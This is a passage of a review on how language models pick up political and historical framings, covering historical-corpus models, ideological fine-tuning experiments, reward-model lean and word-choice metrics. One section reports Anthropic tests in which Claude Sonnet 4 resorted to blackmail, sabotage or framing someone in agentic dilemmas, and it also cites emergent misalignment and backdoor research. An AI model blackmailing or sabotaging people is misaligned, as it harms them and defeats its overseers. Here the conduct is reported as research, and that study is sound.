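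The comparison with real opinion is weaker still. talkie's verdict matched the majority in the oldest available poll on five of the eight Gallup items. Someone flipping a coin would match five or more about 36% of the time. The polls are also later than the training text, by almost four decades for the 1969 question. The paper is inconsistent about whether this version of talkie had been post-trained, which matters because post-training could have introduced modern values.

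In the main experiment, 121 people in the United States and Britain talked with talkie. Some of them said that it endorsed equality in general but not in its judgements of particular groups. The researchers did not formally count these remarks. If the pattern is real, a questionnaire about abstract principles would miss much of what the model had absorbed.

The Polish models in Kocur (2026), *Wieszcz-XIX*, are base models, so they avoid the problem of post-training. Kocur trained three of them, with 47, 107 and 349 million parameters, on about 3.1 billion words of Polish from 1800 to 1918.

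Kocur gave the two larger models the phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", which was common in newspapers of the time. The 107-million model continued with a hostile stereotype of a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness and is unfit for public office. The 349-million model imitated a population report, with invented figures that contradict each other. Because there is only one output per model and the prompt already named the subject in the language of the period, the test shows that the models can produce this discourse, but not how often they would do so unprompted. Given the neutral opening "We are informed from Warsaw that", the 349-million model wrote a birth notice, also a single output.

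To estimate how often prejudice appears, Kocur collected 2,577 continuations of neutral prompts from the largest model. A word list flagged 320 of them, or 12.4%, as mentioning a national, ethnic or religious group. Kocur read 32 of these, chosen without regard to content, and judged three to be prejudiced. If the same share of the other flagged continuations were prejudiced, the rate would be about 1% of all neutral continuations. Because this estimate rests on three cases, it could easily be several times too high or too low.

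Kocur also asked five modern language models to judge 301 continuations flagged by an earlier version of the word list. The share they called prejudiced ranged from 6.3% to 39.9%, even though four of them were given the same written definition and the fifth was given an earlier version that differed only in how to treat cut-off fragments. Disagreement this large is a reason for caution about any study that relies on a single LLM judge.

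Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026), in *TIMECAPSULE*, looked for attitudes in how a model represents words internally. Their model, TimeCapsule, has 1.2 billion parameters and was trained on 136,302 mostly British documents from 1800 to 1875. A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, and words that appear in similar contexts tend to have similar lists. The researchers used a method called t-SNE to plot fifty terms connected with civilisation and empire on a flat map that keeps similar words close together. "Progress" was near "empire", "dominion", "conquest" and "missionary". On the same kind of map for BERT, a modern model, it was near "improvement", "invention" and "machine".

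This would be expected if the model had absorbed the Victorian association of progress with imperial rule. But the evidence is one t-SNE map per model, which can change with the settings, and there is no test of whether the grouping could be chance. BERT is also a different type of model, which learns by filling in gaps from the words on both sides, so some of the difference may not come from the century of the training text. A better comparison would use a pair like talkie and its modern twin.

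The researchers also treat TimeCapsule's mistakes as meaningful. Prompted with the word "computer", the model wrote about an enlarged and infected lung. They suggest that the word was linked to calculation, then to statistics of illness and death, and then to disease. A simpler explanation is that the word was unfamiliar and the small model defaulted to medical prose, which makes up over 7% of its training documents. In the test by Luo and colleagues, TimeCapsule did not give both the right year and a correct detail for any of 394 events from before its cutoff.

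### Asking modern models to write as people of the past

The reverse test is whether a modern model can leave present-day framings behind. Underwood, Nelson and Wilkens (2025), in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*, gave GPT-4o passages from books of 1905 to 1914 and told it to continue in the same style. A separate model, trained to date prose, estimated when each continuation was written. The estimates peaked in the early twentieth century for real passages and in the twenty-first for GPT-4o's continuations. Showing GPT-4o twenty examples instead of one did not help. GPT-1914, a small model trained only on books from 1880 to 1914, produced continuations with almost the same spread of estimated dates as the real passages.

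Fine-tuning GPT-4o-mini on about two thousand period passages also fooled the dating model, but people were harder to fool. For a second experiment, the researchers chose 250 passages on subjects that people now understand differently, such as Alsace, which then belonged to Germany, and the disease beriberi. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini again on these, always testing it on passages left out of its training. Experts then tried to pick the real passage from four unlabelled answers to a question. They chose the real passage 56% of the time, the fine-tuned model's answer 30% of the time, and the answers of ordinary GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 10% and 4% of the time. If the imitations had been perfect, experts would have chosen each answer about 25% of the time. Fine-tuning can change more than style, and in one experiment in the next section, fine-tuning on outdated bird names was enough to do so.

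Polish spelling allows a similar test that needs no judge. Before 1918, printers used both *komisya* and *komisja* for "commission", and that year's spelling rules made the second form standard. The later spelling appeared in 33% of such words in period text that Kocur had kept out of training and 27% in the output of the largest historical model, a difference within the margin of error. Without being told to mix the spellings, the model roughly reproduced the proportions in its training text, much as one would expect from the invented example of "undocumented" and "illegal". Bielik, a modern Polish model, used the later spelling 96% of the time, and adding a 1905 newspaper heading in the old spelling made no real difference. Giving it four sample passages lowered the figure to 45%. Bielik is a base model, so a chatbot might do better. Spelling also carries much less political meaning than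 a contested term, so the result shows how the learning works but is weak evidence about attitudes.

Newer models are much better at imitating writing from the past. Underwood, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Chronologic*, wrote 866 questions based on 187 English texts from 1831 to 1930. The hardest ones require a passage that a particular kind of writer could have produced, such as a Quaker periodical of the 1860s. Another language model scored each answer by comparing it with real and false ones, on a scale where genuine period answers average 90. GPT-4o scored 26.0 on these tasks and GPT-5.6 scored 71.7. A model used to date texts usually placed GPT-6's answers within four years of the requested date.

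In the remaining errors, recent models tend to exaggerate the ways old prose departs from present-day norms. Characters in their nineteenth-century dialogue say "thee" and "thou" where characters in genuine texts would not, and women are exaggeratedly pious. This is still a present-day framing, because it portrays the past by how it differs from the present. When the researchers showed reasoning models their own weak answers beside the genuine ones, the models picked the genuine answer 71% to 84% of the time. This suggests that the caricature does not come only from a lack of knowledge about the period.

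talkie scored just 32.9 on the same writing tasks, but it did better when the researchers measured which of several answers a model found most probable. On questions that required filling a gap in a text, talkie's base model preferred the genuine wording 39.5% of the time, and its modern twin 18.2%. The twins share a design and a training budget, so the text is the most plausible reason for the gap. The score mixes style with outlook, however, and a model could prefer the right answer just because it sounds old.

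### Print, opinion and a blended century

Even a model that reproduced its training text perfectly would not represent what people in the past thought, because publishing was open mainly to educated and well-connected people, and libraries later chose what to keep and scan. Four fifths of the Polish text comes from one digital library in Kraków. In TimeCapsule's text, masculine pronouns are five times as common as feminine ones. The answers talkie gives about married women's paid work draw on what people published, which may differ from what most wives or husbands believed. This could be one reason why the answers match the early polls so poorly.

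A cutoff date also fixes only the end of the period a model's text comes from. TypewriterLM's text covers more than two centuries, and its definitions of words come from different parts of that period. It defined "train" as railway cars behind a locomotive but "coach" as a vehicle drawn by two horses. When asked for writing from a given year in the *Chronologic* questions, talkie's chat version sounded about 13 years too late on average, probably because more of its training text comes from the later decades of its period.

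Writers of the same period also disagreed. One question in *Chronologic* asks how important the British official Thomas Macaulay was to Western education in India. A British colonial report of 1882 says his advocacy decided the matter. The Indian nationalist historian Baman Das Basu wrote in 1922 that Indians had introduced Western education themselves, and that the Hindu College was older than Macaulay's memorandum. Both accounts were written before 1931. A historical model's default answer may depend mostly on how many colonial reports and nationalist histories a library in England or America chose to keep.

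## Fine-tuning experiments in which a narrow lesson shifts a whole outlook

Fine-tuning can change a finished model's outlook with far less text than the billions of words that shaped the historical models. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a model on outdated names for birds, and its answers then read as if they came from the nineteenth century. The names express no view about society, but they presumably appeared in the model's pretraining data alongside other writing from the period when they were in use.

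*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026) cites this result as a sign that harmless examples can change the identity a model adopts. The paper's own experiments test whether fine-tuning on ordinary answers about economics or music can change how a model discusses crime, medicine or the environment, an effect it calls ideological generalisation. If this effect is common, a model's framing of a subject need not come from any text or rule about that subject.

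### From openly political examples to ordinary ones

In *How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?*, Chen, He and colleagues (2024) had already found that a political leaning learned on one subject can spread to others. They used GPT-4 to generate roughly 6,000 questions on six subjects, including immigration, race and science, with a left-leaning and a right-leaning answer to each. They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B on about 1,000 answers from one subject and one side, leaving out questions that also touched on another of the six subjects.

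GPT-4 labelled the resulting answers left, right or neutral, and the score for each subject was the share of right-leaning answers minus the share of left-leaning ones. Both models moved towards the side of their training examples on most subjects, including those absent from training. For instance, GPT-3.5 trained on right-leaning answers about race leaned strongly to the right on science. A hundred examples were enough to produce a shift, and the shift still occurred when political examples made up only 2% of the training set.

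Those answers avoided obvious political labels but still took sides on political questions. Graham and colleagues used much milder material, including:

- 200 questions on economics, each with a right-leaning, a left-leaning and a balanced answer in dry academic prose
- 100 short questions about musical taste, with answers that prefer either country music or pop, indie and hip-hop
- 62 practical questions on business and finance, again with three answers each
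- 50 questions on workplace policy, with answers in the style of a human-resources consultant who looks for systemic causes and takes the affected employee's perspective

One economics question is about the best tax base. The right-leaning answer is mostly about how taxes on capital discourage investment, and the left-leaning one is mostly about the concentration of wealth at the top.

Claude models wrote these answers. For economics, they followed a written description of each perspective, which included an instruction to avoid parties, politicians and partisan vocabulary. The researchers reviewed every answer to make sure it was factually defensible, and all the sets passed OpenAI's automatic screening of fine-tuning data. The researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on one set at a time. The training examples did not include the descriptions, so GPT-4.1 never received a rule about politics,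 though a rule had shaped the text it learned from.

### How far the shift reached

An LLM judge, also GPT-4.1, scored the political lean of each answer from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each test question, the researchers calculated

shift = average lean after fine-tuning − average lean before

and then averaged the shifts for each subject. If a subject's answers averaged 0.6 before and 0.4 after, the shift is −0.2. The researchers use the word breadth for the range of subjects on which the shift is reliably different from zero.

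Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics produced an average shift of −0.19 on subjects outside economics, including criminal justice, medicine and cultural taste. Fine-tuning on left-leaning economics produced a shift of +0.17. Answers about everyday matters such as holidays and food moved less, and answers to control questions, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing, barely moved. Training on the business and finance answers had about three quarters of the effect of training on the academic ones. Training on the 50 workplace answers, which were the most like what a company would really use, produced a shift of +0.15.

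Judges from three other model families gave almost the same scores, and the pattern also appeared in a multiple-choice test that needed no judge. All the political versions stayed within one percentage point of the original model's accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems, so a company that checked only whether its model still worked would not have noticed the change.

Claude wrote the main training sets, so the researchers also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on human-written questions and answers from think tank websites. Text from conservative think tanks shifted the model by −0.07 and text from progressive ones by +0.11, which shows that the effect does not depend on machine-written text. But these pages discuss taxes, guns and immigration directly, so they are a weaker test of whether the effect spreads from unpolitical material.

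### Extreme answers on both sides

Graham and colleagues also wrote 85 leading prompts about hard-right views, such as race science and antisemitism, and 85 about hard-left ones, such as denial of communist atrocities and support for revolutionary violence. The judge scored each answer from 0 (nothing extreme) to 1 (fully extreme).

| Fine-tuning examples | Score on right-wing prompts | Score on left-wing prompts |
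|---|---|---|
| None (original GPT-4.1) | 0.09 | 0.11 |
| Right-leaning economics | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Balanced economics | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| Left-leaning economics | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Right-leaning economics in a chatbot's tone | 0.29 | 0.14 |
| Left-leaning economics in a chatbot's tone | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| Preference for country music | 0.65 | 0.30 |
| Preference for pop, indie and hip-hop | 0.28 | 0.40 |
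| Workplace policy | 0.07 | 0.33 |

The model with left-leaning economics training, when asked for the best case for violent revolution, argued that redistributing power usually takes violence or a credible threat of it. The model with right-leaning training, when asked a plain question about Black people, attributed remaining disparities mainly to skills and preferences rather than present discrimination.

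A shift to the right or left cannot explain all of these scores. Fine-tuning on right-leaning economics raised the score on left-wing prompts to 0.31, slightly higher than the score on right-wing ones. Balanced economics raised the right-wing score exactly as much as right-leaning economics did. This is likely because fine-tuning also made the model less cautious. The prompts invite an extreme answer, and a model that has learned to write like an academic paper may develop whatever thesis the prompt supplies. The test therefore does not separate a weaker tendency to refuse from a changed outlook.

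The researchers also had the same economic arguments rewritten in the conversational style of an ordinary assistant, and the results support this explanation. Training on the rewritten right-leaning arguments hardly raised the left-wing score, and training on the left-leaning ones did not raise the right-wing score at all. But an academic tone cannot be the whole explanation, because the short, casual answers about music also raised both scores. Those answers may have taught the model to give blunt opinions.

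### The same examples in the prompt

A model can also pick up a perspective from examples in its prompt, without training. The researchers put five of the training examples in the prompt of the original GPT-4.1 and told it to keep the same style, perspective and values on all topics. They use "amplification" to mean the extra shift that fine-tuning causes beyond the shift from prompting.

On economics questions, a few economic arguments in the prompt produced most of the shift that fine-tuning did. Right-leaning arguments shifted the answers by −0.21, compared with −0.26 after fine-tuning, and left-leaning ones by +0.17, compared with +0.24. On other subjects, left-leaning arguments in the prompt still shifted answers by about +0.15, compared with +0.21 after fine-tuning, but right-leaning ones shifted them by only −0.01 on average, compared with about −0.2.

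The researchers recommend the prompt test as a low-effort way to preview what fine-tuning will do. Judging by these numbers, it would have given almost no warning about the right-leaning economics set. The comparison is also uneven, because the prompt contained five examples and fine-tuning went through all 200 four times. Some of the amplification may come from the number of examples rather than the method.

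### A second model and a diluted dose

The researchers repeated the experiments on Gemma 3 12B, an open model from Google. The shifts were smaller, at −0.04 for right-leaning economics answers and +0.09 for left-leaning ones. Balanced economics answers moved the model by −0.06, further to the right than the right-leaning answers did. Even scientifically accurate answers about food safety, which have no political content, moved it by −0.03.

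Gemma's answers originally averaged 0.58, slightly left of the midpoint, and fine-tuning on balanced economics text brought the average to 0.52. Dry technical text may move a mildly left-leaning chatbot towards the middle regardless of the text's content, so the Gemma results are not good evidence that the right-leaning arguments caused the move to the right. The result for left-leaning economics is more convincing because it goes against this effect.

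GPT-4.1 shows traces of the same problem. On the Political Compass, a popular questionnaire with an economic scale from −10 (left) to 10 (right), the original model scored −8.4, the version trained on right-leaning economics scored −4.0, and the balanced version scored −3.5. But training on right-leaning answers written in a chatbot's tone brought the score to +1.4. The right-leaning version was also closer to Republicans than the balanced one on survey questions from the Pew Research Center.

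Companies usually train models on a mix of examples, so the researchers also trained GPT-4.1 on equal numbers of economics answers and neutral answers about programming and everyday tasks. With left-leaning economics answers, the average shift shrank from +0.20 to +0.10 but remained reliable on all ten subjects outside economics. With right-leaning answers, it shrank to −0.02 and remained reliable on only two of those subjects. The researchers suggest that the results differed because GPT-4.1 leaned left to begin with, since the neutral examples came from GPT-4.1 itself and would tend to pull the model back to where it started.

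### Why a broad lesson can be easier to learn

Fine-tuning penalises a model only for its predictions on the training examples. A model can fit 200 market-friendly answers by changing its views on economics alone, or by writing more like the kind of person who would give such answers, including that person's other opinions. Both changes improve the predictions on economics, and no example shows that the model's answers on criminal justice should stay the same. If pretraining has already taught the model to imitate many kinds of writer, imitating one of them more may take a smaller adjustment than learning a new rule for one subject.

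A simplified calculation shows how faint clues could add up. Suppose each answer is r times as likely to come from a conservative writer as from a typical one. After n independent answers,

odds of a conservative writer = original odds × rⁿ

With r = 1.1, a single answer provides almost no evidence. Five answers multiply the odds by 1.6, and 200 multiply them by about 190 million. Fine-tuning does not literally perform this calculation, and answers from one source overlap so much that 200 of them provide far less evidence than 200 independent ones would. But the calculation shows why a reviewer who finds each example harmless can still miss what the set has in common, and why five examples in a prompt might have less effect than a full training set.

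A model must learn the link between music and politics in pretraining. In a blind check, six language models from six companies sorted the music answers and the multiple-choice options into left and right, and matched the researchers' labels 92% of the time. The association between country music and conservatism must therefore be common in the text that models learn from. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that describing a persona in the prompt also changes the political answers of seven open models, and that larger models shift more. On this account, pretraining teaches a model which views occur together, and fine-tuning on one of them brings out the rest.

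Direct evidence for the mechanism comes from related experiments. Fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it give harmful answers about unrelated matters, an effect called emergent misalignment. According to Graham and colleagues, Soligo and colleagues (2026) showed that the broad change is the easier solution for the model in such cases. Graham and colleagues' own evidence consists of observations about individual answers. A version of GPT-4.1 that had learned to answer like a snobbish professor of classical music gave right-leaning answers on race and transgender people but left-leaning ones on the environment. This mixture fits a model imitating a character better than one moving along a single political scale.

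After right-leaning economics training, GPT-4.1 also more often chose to turn right, stir clockwise or go to starboard, and left-leaning training had roughly the opposite effect. These results fit less well with the idea that the model adopts a conservative economist's outlook, because conservative economists have no known preference for these directions. The researchers suspect a shallow association between words, and some of the political shift could come from similar associations. They leave the cause of the overall effect open.

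### Reward models that lean left

Preference training is another way a lesson about one thing could affect another. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) first tested three public reward models trained on human preference ratings. All three scored left-leaning statements higher than right-leaning ones on the same topics. The raters' own political views could easily explain this result.

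The researchers then tried to remove the raters' opinions by training reward models to give high scores to true statements and low scores to false ones. They trained three sizes of Pythia on each of four datasets, which covered facts from Wikipedia, school science, everyday facts, and questions designed to draw out false answers. Each of the twelve reward models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements that GPT-3.5 had written in a similar style and length. Eleven of the models gave the left-leaning statements a higher average score, and the gap usually grew with model size.

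Political content in the training data is an unlikely cause, since Fulay and colleagues found it in only about 2% of one collection and less than 1% of the others, and removed it before training. Wording is another possible cause. If false statements and right-leaning ones both contain more words such as "not", a reward model could learn to score statements containing them lower. To test this, the researchers trained a simple model that considers only short sequences of words. It showed a similar lean after training on the everyday facts, which a language model had written, but its results on the other three collections were not clearly related to those of the larger models. Fulay and colleagues did not identify the source of the remaining lean.

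The left-wing lean was strongest on topics such as climate, energy and labour unions. On taxation, both groups of reward models preferred the right-leaning statements, which counts against the explanation that reward models prefer everything that sounds left-wing. Accuracy might explain part of the climate result, since some political claims about climate contradict the science, but a statement in favour of unions is not true in the way that a fact about chemistry is.

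A later paper, *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025), argues that the usual aims of post-training, to make models helpful, honest and harmless, contain moral assumptions that correlate strongly with left-leaning principles. This could explain the left-leaning bias of the reward models trained on human ratings, because raters reward harmless answers. It is less convincing for the reward models trained only to tell true statements from false ones.

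*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) traces biases of this kind to the base model. That would fit the Pythia results, since a reward model is a base model with further training, and Ceron and colleagues found more left-leaning than right-leaning documents in Pythia's pretraining text. The inference about writers could also contribute. If people who write accurately about science online lean left on average, training a model to prefer accurate science could also lead it to prefer their politics. The 2024 study did not test that. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) addresses the broader question of whose opinions a reward model rewards.

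Fulay and colleagues tested only the reward models, not chatbots trained with them. How much of the reward models' political lean a chatbot picks up depends on how often its training includes choices between politically different answers.

### Values that stay where training put them

Anthropic's experience suggests that narrow lessons do not always spread, so a few hundred good examples may not be enough to give a model good values. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which a model works with tools such as email and can reach its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing somebody for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of trials.

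The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 very similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well, but this reduced the rate only to 15%. They then generated new training answers with an extra instruction to think about ethics, and removed the instruction before training. The assistant behaved no better in these examples, but its answers contained more reasoning about values, and the rate fell to about 3%. But training on dilemmas close to the test did not improve the model's results on separate audits of a much wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model that had received such training, almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, but it misbehaved much more often than its successors in situations far from its training.

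The original problem was also a failure to generalise. Most of the earlier safety training consisted of ordinary conversations, and the good behaviour it taught did not fully carry over to tool use. The model also behaved worse when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training had evidently tied some of the good behaviour to the Claude character rather than to everything the model might write.

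In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) similarly judges that Anthropic's training often generalises poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character tend to change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgement comes from inside Anthropic, which has little reason to exaggerate such a weakness.

Some of the training in *Teaching Claude Why* carried over to situations unlike the training examples. One set of examples showed Claude advising people who faced ethical dilemmas. With 3 million tokens of this material, the model did as well on the test as with about 85 million tokens of dilemmas that resembled the test, and it had the best overall result on the audit. In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on stories about admirable AIs and documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of how Claude should behave. The blackmail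 rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories were not specifically about blackmail. In a separate test, the benefits of training on the constitution persisted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers.

These experiments measure conduct in ethical dilemmas, and a result about blackmail may not apply to whether a model writes "undocumented" or "illegal". They also involve an explicit text, the constitution. They still show that training can produce the right answers in one setting without changing the outlook behind them.

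### When a lesson spreads

The two bodies of evidence conflict less than they seem to, partly because the researchers judge results by different standards. Graham and colleagues count a subject as affected if its average shift is reliably different from zero, even if most answers barely change. Kutasov and colleagues want misconduct to disappear almost completely. A drop in the overall misconduct rate from 22% to 15% would count as successful generalisation by the first standard and as a failure by the second.

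They also differ in how the tests departed from training. The economics models faced new topics, but they were still answering single questions from a user, as in training. Claude had to move from conversation to independent work with tools. A lesson might spread easily across topics but poorly across situations. If so, a chatbot with a political lean could lose much of that lean when it works as an agent. One way to test this would be to fine-tune a model on the economics answers and then give it tasks such as sorting job applications or drafting reports.

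Familiarity may best explain why some narrow lessons spread and others don't. Pretraining data contains a lot of writing by people whose views on taxes, crime and the environment go together, so training on a few answers about taxes can bring out a pattern the model already has. The character Anthropic wants, however, hardly existed in older text. Kutasov and colleagues suspect that where safety training leaves gaps, the model falls back on what it learned about AIs in pretraining, much of it from science fiction. Ten thousand examples of resisting temptation may teach only that the assistant resists in similar scenes. Examples that include reasons give more information about the assistant's character, which could be why they worked better.

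Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this explanation. They added a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning in which models read synthetic documents discussing a specification of their intended behaviour. Two models that then received identical fine-tuning could end up with different values, depending on which specification the documents had discussed. Differences in what the models had learned before fine-tuning may also explain why right-leaning economics moved GPT-4.1 so much further than it moved Gemma, though the two models differ in size and training method as well.

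## Which words models choose when several are available

Most of the fine-tuning experiments scored the political lean of whole answers, which reveals little about word choice. A model could argue for open borders and still write "illegal immigrants" throughout. Word choice is also easier to measure than political lean, because a simple program can count contested terms without an LLM judge.

### Counts, probabilities and odds

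The most direct method is to ask a model for many texts on a subject and count how often it uses each competing term. The request has to avoid the vocabulary of either side, because Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found that contested terms in a question shifted the answers of all ten models they tested.

Counts also depend on a setting called temperature, which controls how randomly the software picks tokens. At a temperature of 1, it draws them according to the model's own probabilities. At a temperature of T, it first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. If a model gives one word twice the probability of another, a temperature of 0.5 makes that word four times as probable as the other. Texts generated at a temperature below 1 can therefore show a stronger preference than the model learned.

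Using fixed sentences avoids this problem. Researchers give the model the start of a sentence, such as "The new law affects", and record the probability it assigns to each term as the continuation. If a term consists of several tokens, they multiply the tokens' probabilities. They need many sentences, because a preference for a term in one sentence may not hold in another. They also need access to the probabilities, which companies do not always provide.

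Neither method shows whether a model prefers a term more strongly than the people who wrote its training text did. To find out, researchers compare the model with a reference corpus, a collection of text in which they can count the terms. In an invented example, a model gives "undocumented" a probability of 0.6 and "illegal" 0.1, while writers in the corpus use "undocumented" 40% of the time and "illegal" 30% of the time in the same position. Other words make up the rest.

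odds in the model = 0.6 / 0.1 = 6

odds in the corpus = 0.4 / 0.3 ≈ 1.33

odds ratio = 6 / 1.33 = 4.5

The odds of "undocumented" over "illegal" are 4.5 times higher in the model than in the corpus. A ratio of 1 would suggest copying, because pretraining alone would bring a model close to the proportions in its text. A ratio of 4.5 suggests amplification, meaning that something strengthened the preference. A ratio below 1 would mean that the model had moved towards "illegal". Researchers often take the logarithm of the ratio, so that equal shifts in opposite directions get scores of the same size, such as 1.5 and −1.5 for a 4.5-fold shift.

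This reasoning fails if the reference corpus differs from the text the model learned from. Developers rarely publish their training text, so researchers use substitutes. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025), for example, uses the Arabic and English parts of mC4, a public collection of web pages. If the training text in the invented example had contained "undocumented" six times as often as "illegal", the model would have reproduced that ratio exactly, and the apparent amplification would come from the choice of corpus.

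Even real amplification may have nothing to do with politics. *Losing our Tail, Again* (2025) reviews evidence that translation systems overuse forms that are already frequent. They too often translated the English word "president" into French as the masculine *président* rather than the feminine *présidente*. When researchers repeatedly trained systems on the output of earlier ones, the rare plural *présidentes* disappeared.

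Preference training may also affect which words models choose. *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) examines whether people's ratings lead models to overuse certain words and proposes a way to identify such words in one of Meta's Llama models. Raters who just like how a word sounds could make it more common without a political motive or any rule about the word.

Researchers therefore need to compare political words with ordinary ones to show that amplification is political. If a model exaggerates the lead of "car" over "automobile" as much as it exaggerates the lead of "undocumented" over "illegal", it generally favours common words. *AI-Associated Lexical Shifts Across 34 Languages* (2026) uses a design that could supply this comparison. The researchers had GPT-4.1 continue news articles in 34 languages, then compared how often each word appeared in its continuations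 and in matching text by people. The matching keeps the subject roughly constant, and the search covers the whole vocabulary rather than a list of political terms.

### Phrases from Congress

Rozado compared the vocabulary of models with that of speeches in the US Congress, a method that economists introduced in 2010 to estimate the slant of newspapers. Rozado collected remarks from 2010 to 2022, removed common words such as "and", counted every two-word phrase, and then used a chi-squared statistic to select the 1,000 phrases most typical of each party. A phrase scores higher if it is frequent as well as if it is one-sided. If the parties speak equally often, a phrase that one party uses 300 times and the other 100 times scores about a hundred times higher than a phrase that one uses three times and the other once.

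The Democratic list included "gun violence", "minimum wage" and "voting rights", and the Republican list "illegal immigrants", "religious freedom" and "government spending". To exclude phrases that hardly anyone uses outside Congress, Rozado kept only those among the 200,000 most frequent in a sample of New York Times articles. This probably removed a lot of procedural jargon, but it would also have removed any partisan phrase that the Times rarely prints.

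Each model wrote 30 policy recommendations on each of 27 topics and 15 comments on each of 290 public figures. For each party, Rozado then calculated the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how much two sets of proportions differ:

JSD(P, Q) = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

P holds the proportions in which the model uses the phrases, Q holds the party's proportions, and M is the average of the two. KL(P, M) is the sum of P × log₂(P/M) over all phrases. The divergence is 0 if the proportions are identical and 1 if the model and the party have no phrase in common. A model's score is its divergence from the Democrats minus its divergence from the Republicans, so a negative score means the model writes more like the Democrats.

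In a hypothetical case with two phrases, "gun violence" makes up 80% of a model's uses and "tax increases" 20%. The split is 70 to 30 among Democrats and 30 to 70 among Republicans. The model's divergence is about 0.01 from Democrats and 0.19 from Republicans, which gives a score of −0.18.

All 20 finished assistants scored closer to the Democrats. So did the six base models, though less strongly. To check the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The scores had a correlation of 0.80 with the outlets' political bias ratings from the company AllSides.

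That correlation shows that the method can rank outlets from left to right, but not that a score of zero is neutral. Rozado suggests that Democrats' phrases may be more common in everyday language, in which case any ordinary writer would look somewhat Democratic. Results for two models that Rozado trained on partisan text fit this suggestion. The left-wing model used far more Democratic phrases, but the right-wing model used only slightly more Republican ones.

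Many of the phrases also name a subject rather than take a side on it. Republicans, for example, also use the term "minimum wage" when they discuss the policy. A model that writes often about wages and rarely about the Marine Corps, another phrase Republicans favour, will score as Democratic even if it avoids every contested term. Choosing which subjects to mention is also a form of framing, but it is different from preferring one side's words. About 84% of the texts were comments on public figures, so the scores may depend heavily on which subjects models bring up when writing about politicians.

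Rozado also set the temperature at random between 0 and 1 for each request. That exaggerates any preference a model has, so the size of the lean in these texts is less reliable than its direction. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) applies the same phrase-based method to Reddit comments, using phrases from the 2021 Congress, and compares the results with seven other automatic measures.

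If the assistants do lean more than the base models, the difference must come from post-training. Raters' own tastes could produce it, but Rozado notes that raters may also guess what their employer wants. Such a guess would affect a model much as a written guideline would, but it would not appear in any document the company gave its raters.

### Charged words in fixed sentences

In April 2026, Morgin.ai published a study of words that models seem to avoid without refusing anything. According to llmmadness's *Research Reveals AI Models Show 'Flinch' Effect in Word Probability Allocation*, the study began as a betting project. The team wanted to fine-tune a model to imitate Karoline Leavitt, the White House press secretary, and bet on which words she would use at briefings. But the model kept replacing her harsher words with milder ones, however much they trained it.

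The team then measured the probability that seven base models from five developers gave to charged words in fixed sentences, using Pythia as the baseline. They called a shortfall from the expected probability a "flinch". In one example, the charged word after "The family faces immediate" was "deportation", but a model from Alibaba's Qwen family gave "financial" a higher probability.

Models pretrained on text filtered for safety gave charged words only a fraction of the probability that models trained on open data gave them. The reduction remained in a version altered to refuse less. This suggests that a model's tendency to refuse and its choice of words are at least partly separate, and that a model can lean towards euphemism before any post-training.

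The baseline is the weakest part of the study because there is no correct probability for a word. "The family faces immediate financial" could continue fluently with "hardship". A model that predicts one token at a time can't use the later words about losing "any legal recourse", which make "deportation" the better guess. Pythia's probabilities reflect its training text, The Pile, which includes many US court opinions. Deportation is a common subject there, so a model trained on ordinary web pages might give the word a lower probability even without any filtering.

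Models also differ in how they spread probability over all words, charged or neutral. The team could have checked for this with a list of foods. If a model also gave "cauliflower" and "burrito" much less probability than Pythia did, the gap for "deportation" would not show that it avoids harsh language.

Even if the gap is real and specific to charged words, it could come from filtering rather than from a preference that the model developed against its training text. If a developer removes pages with many slurs, slurs will be rare in the remaining text, and a model that matches that text perfectly will rarely produce them. The model would seem to avoid slurs compared with Pythia, but its odds ratio compared with its own training text would be 1. Whether such a model has absorbed a framing "without explicit rules" depends on the filter, because someone may have used an explicit list of words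 to select the training text, even though no rule governed the model's output.

A base model's pretraining text may also be filtered or include text written by other models. Google filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances", and Alibaba's pretraining text for Qwen2 included instruction examples and text that an earlier Qwen model had generated. Through such generated text, a base model could pick up cautious phrasing that an earlier model learned in post-training.

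A controlled experiment would train the same model twice, with and without the filter. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* did this for a filter on hazardous technical knowledge, training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens and comparison models on the same dataset after filtering. A similar experiment with a filter for offensive language would show how much of the flinch comes from pages removed from the training data. The Morgin.ai study has no such comparison, so it shows that base models differ in how readily they produce harsh words, but not why.

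### Gender-neutral forms

Models don't always choose the more progressive or milder word, though the studies by Rozado and Morgin.ai could give that impression. Watson, Lee and colleagues (2025) found a different pattern for gender in *Do language models practice what they preach?*. They tested nine models on 52 sets of role nouns, such as "congressperson", "congresswoman" and "congressman", and on 40 sentences that needed a pronoun, where the gender-neutral choice was singular "they". Each sentence appeared with 40 names, half of them gender-neutral.

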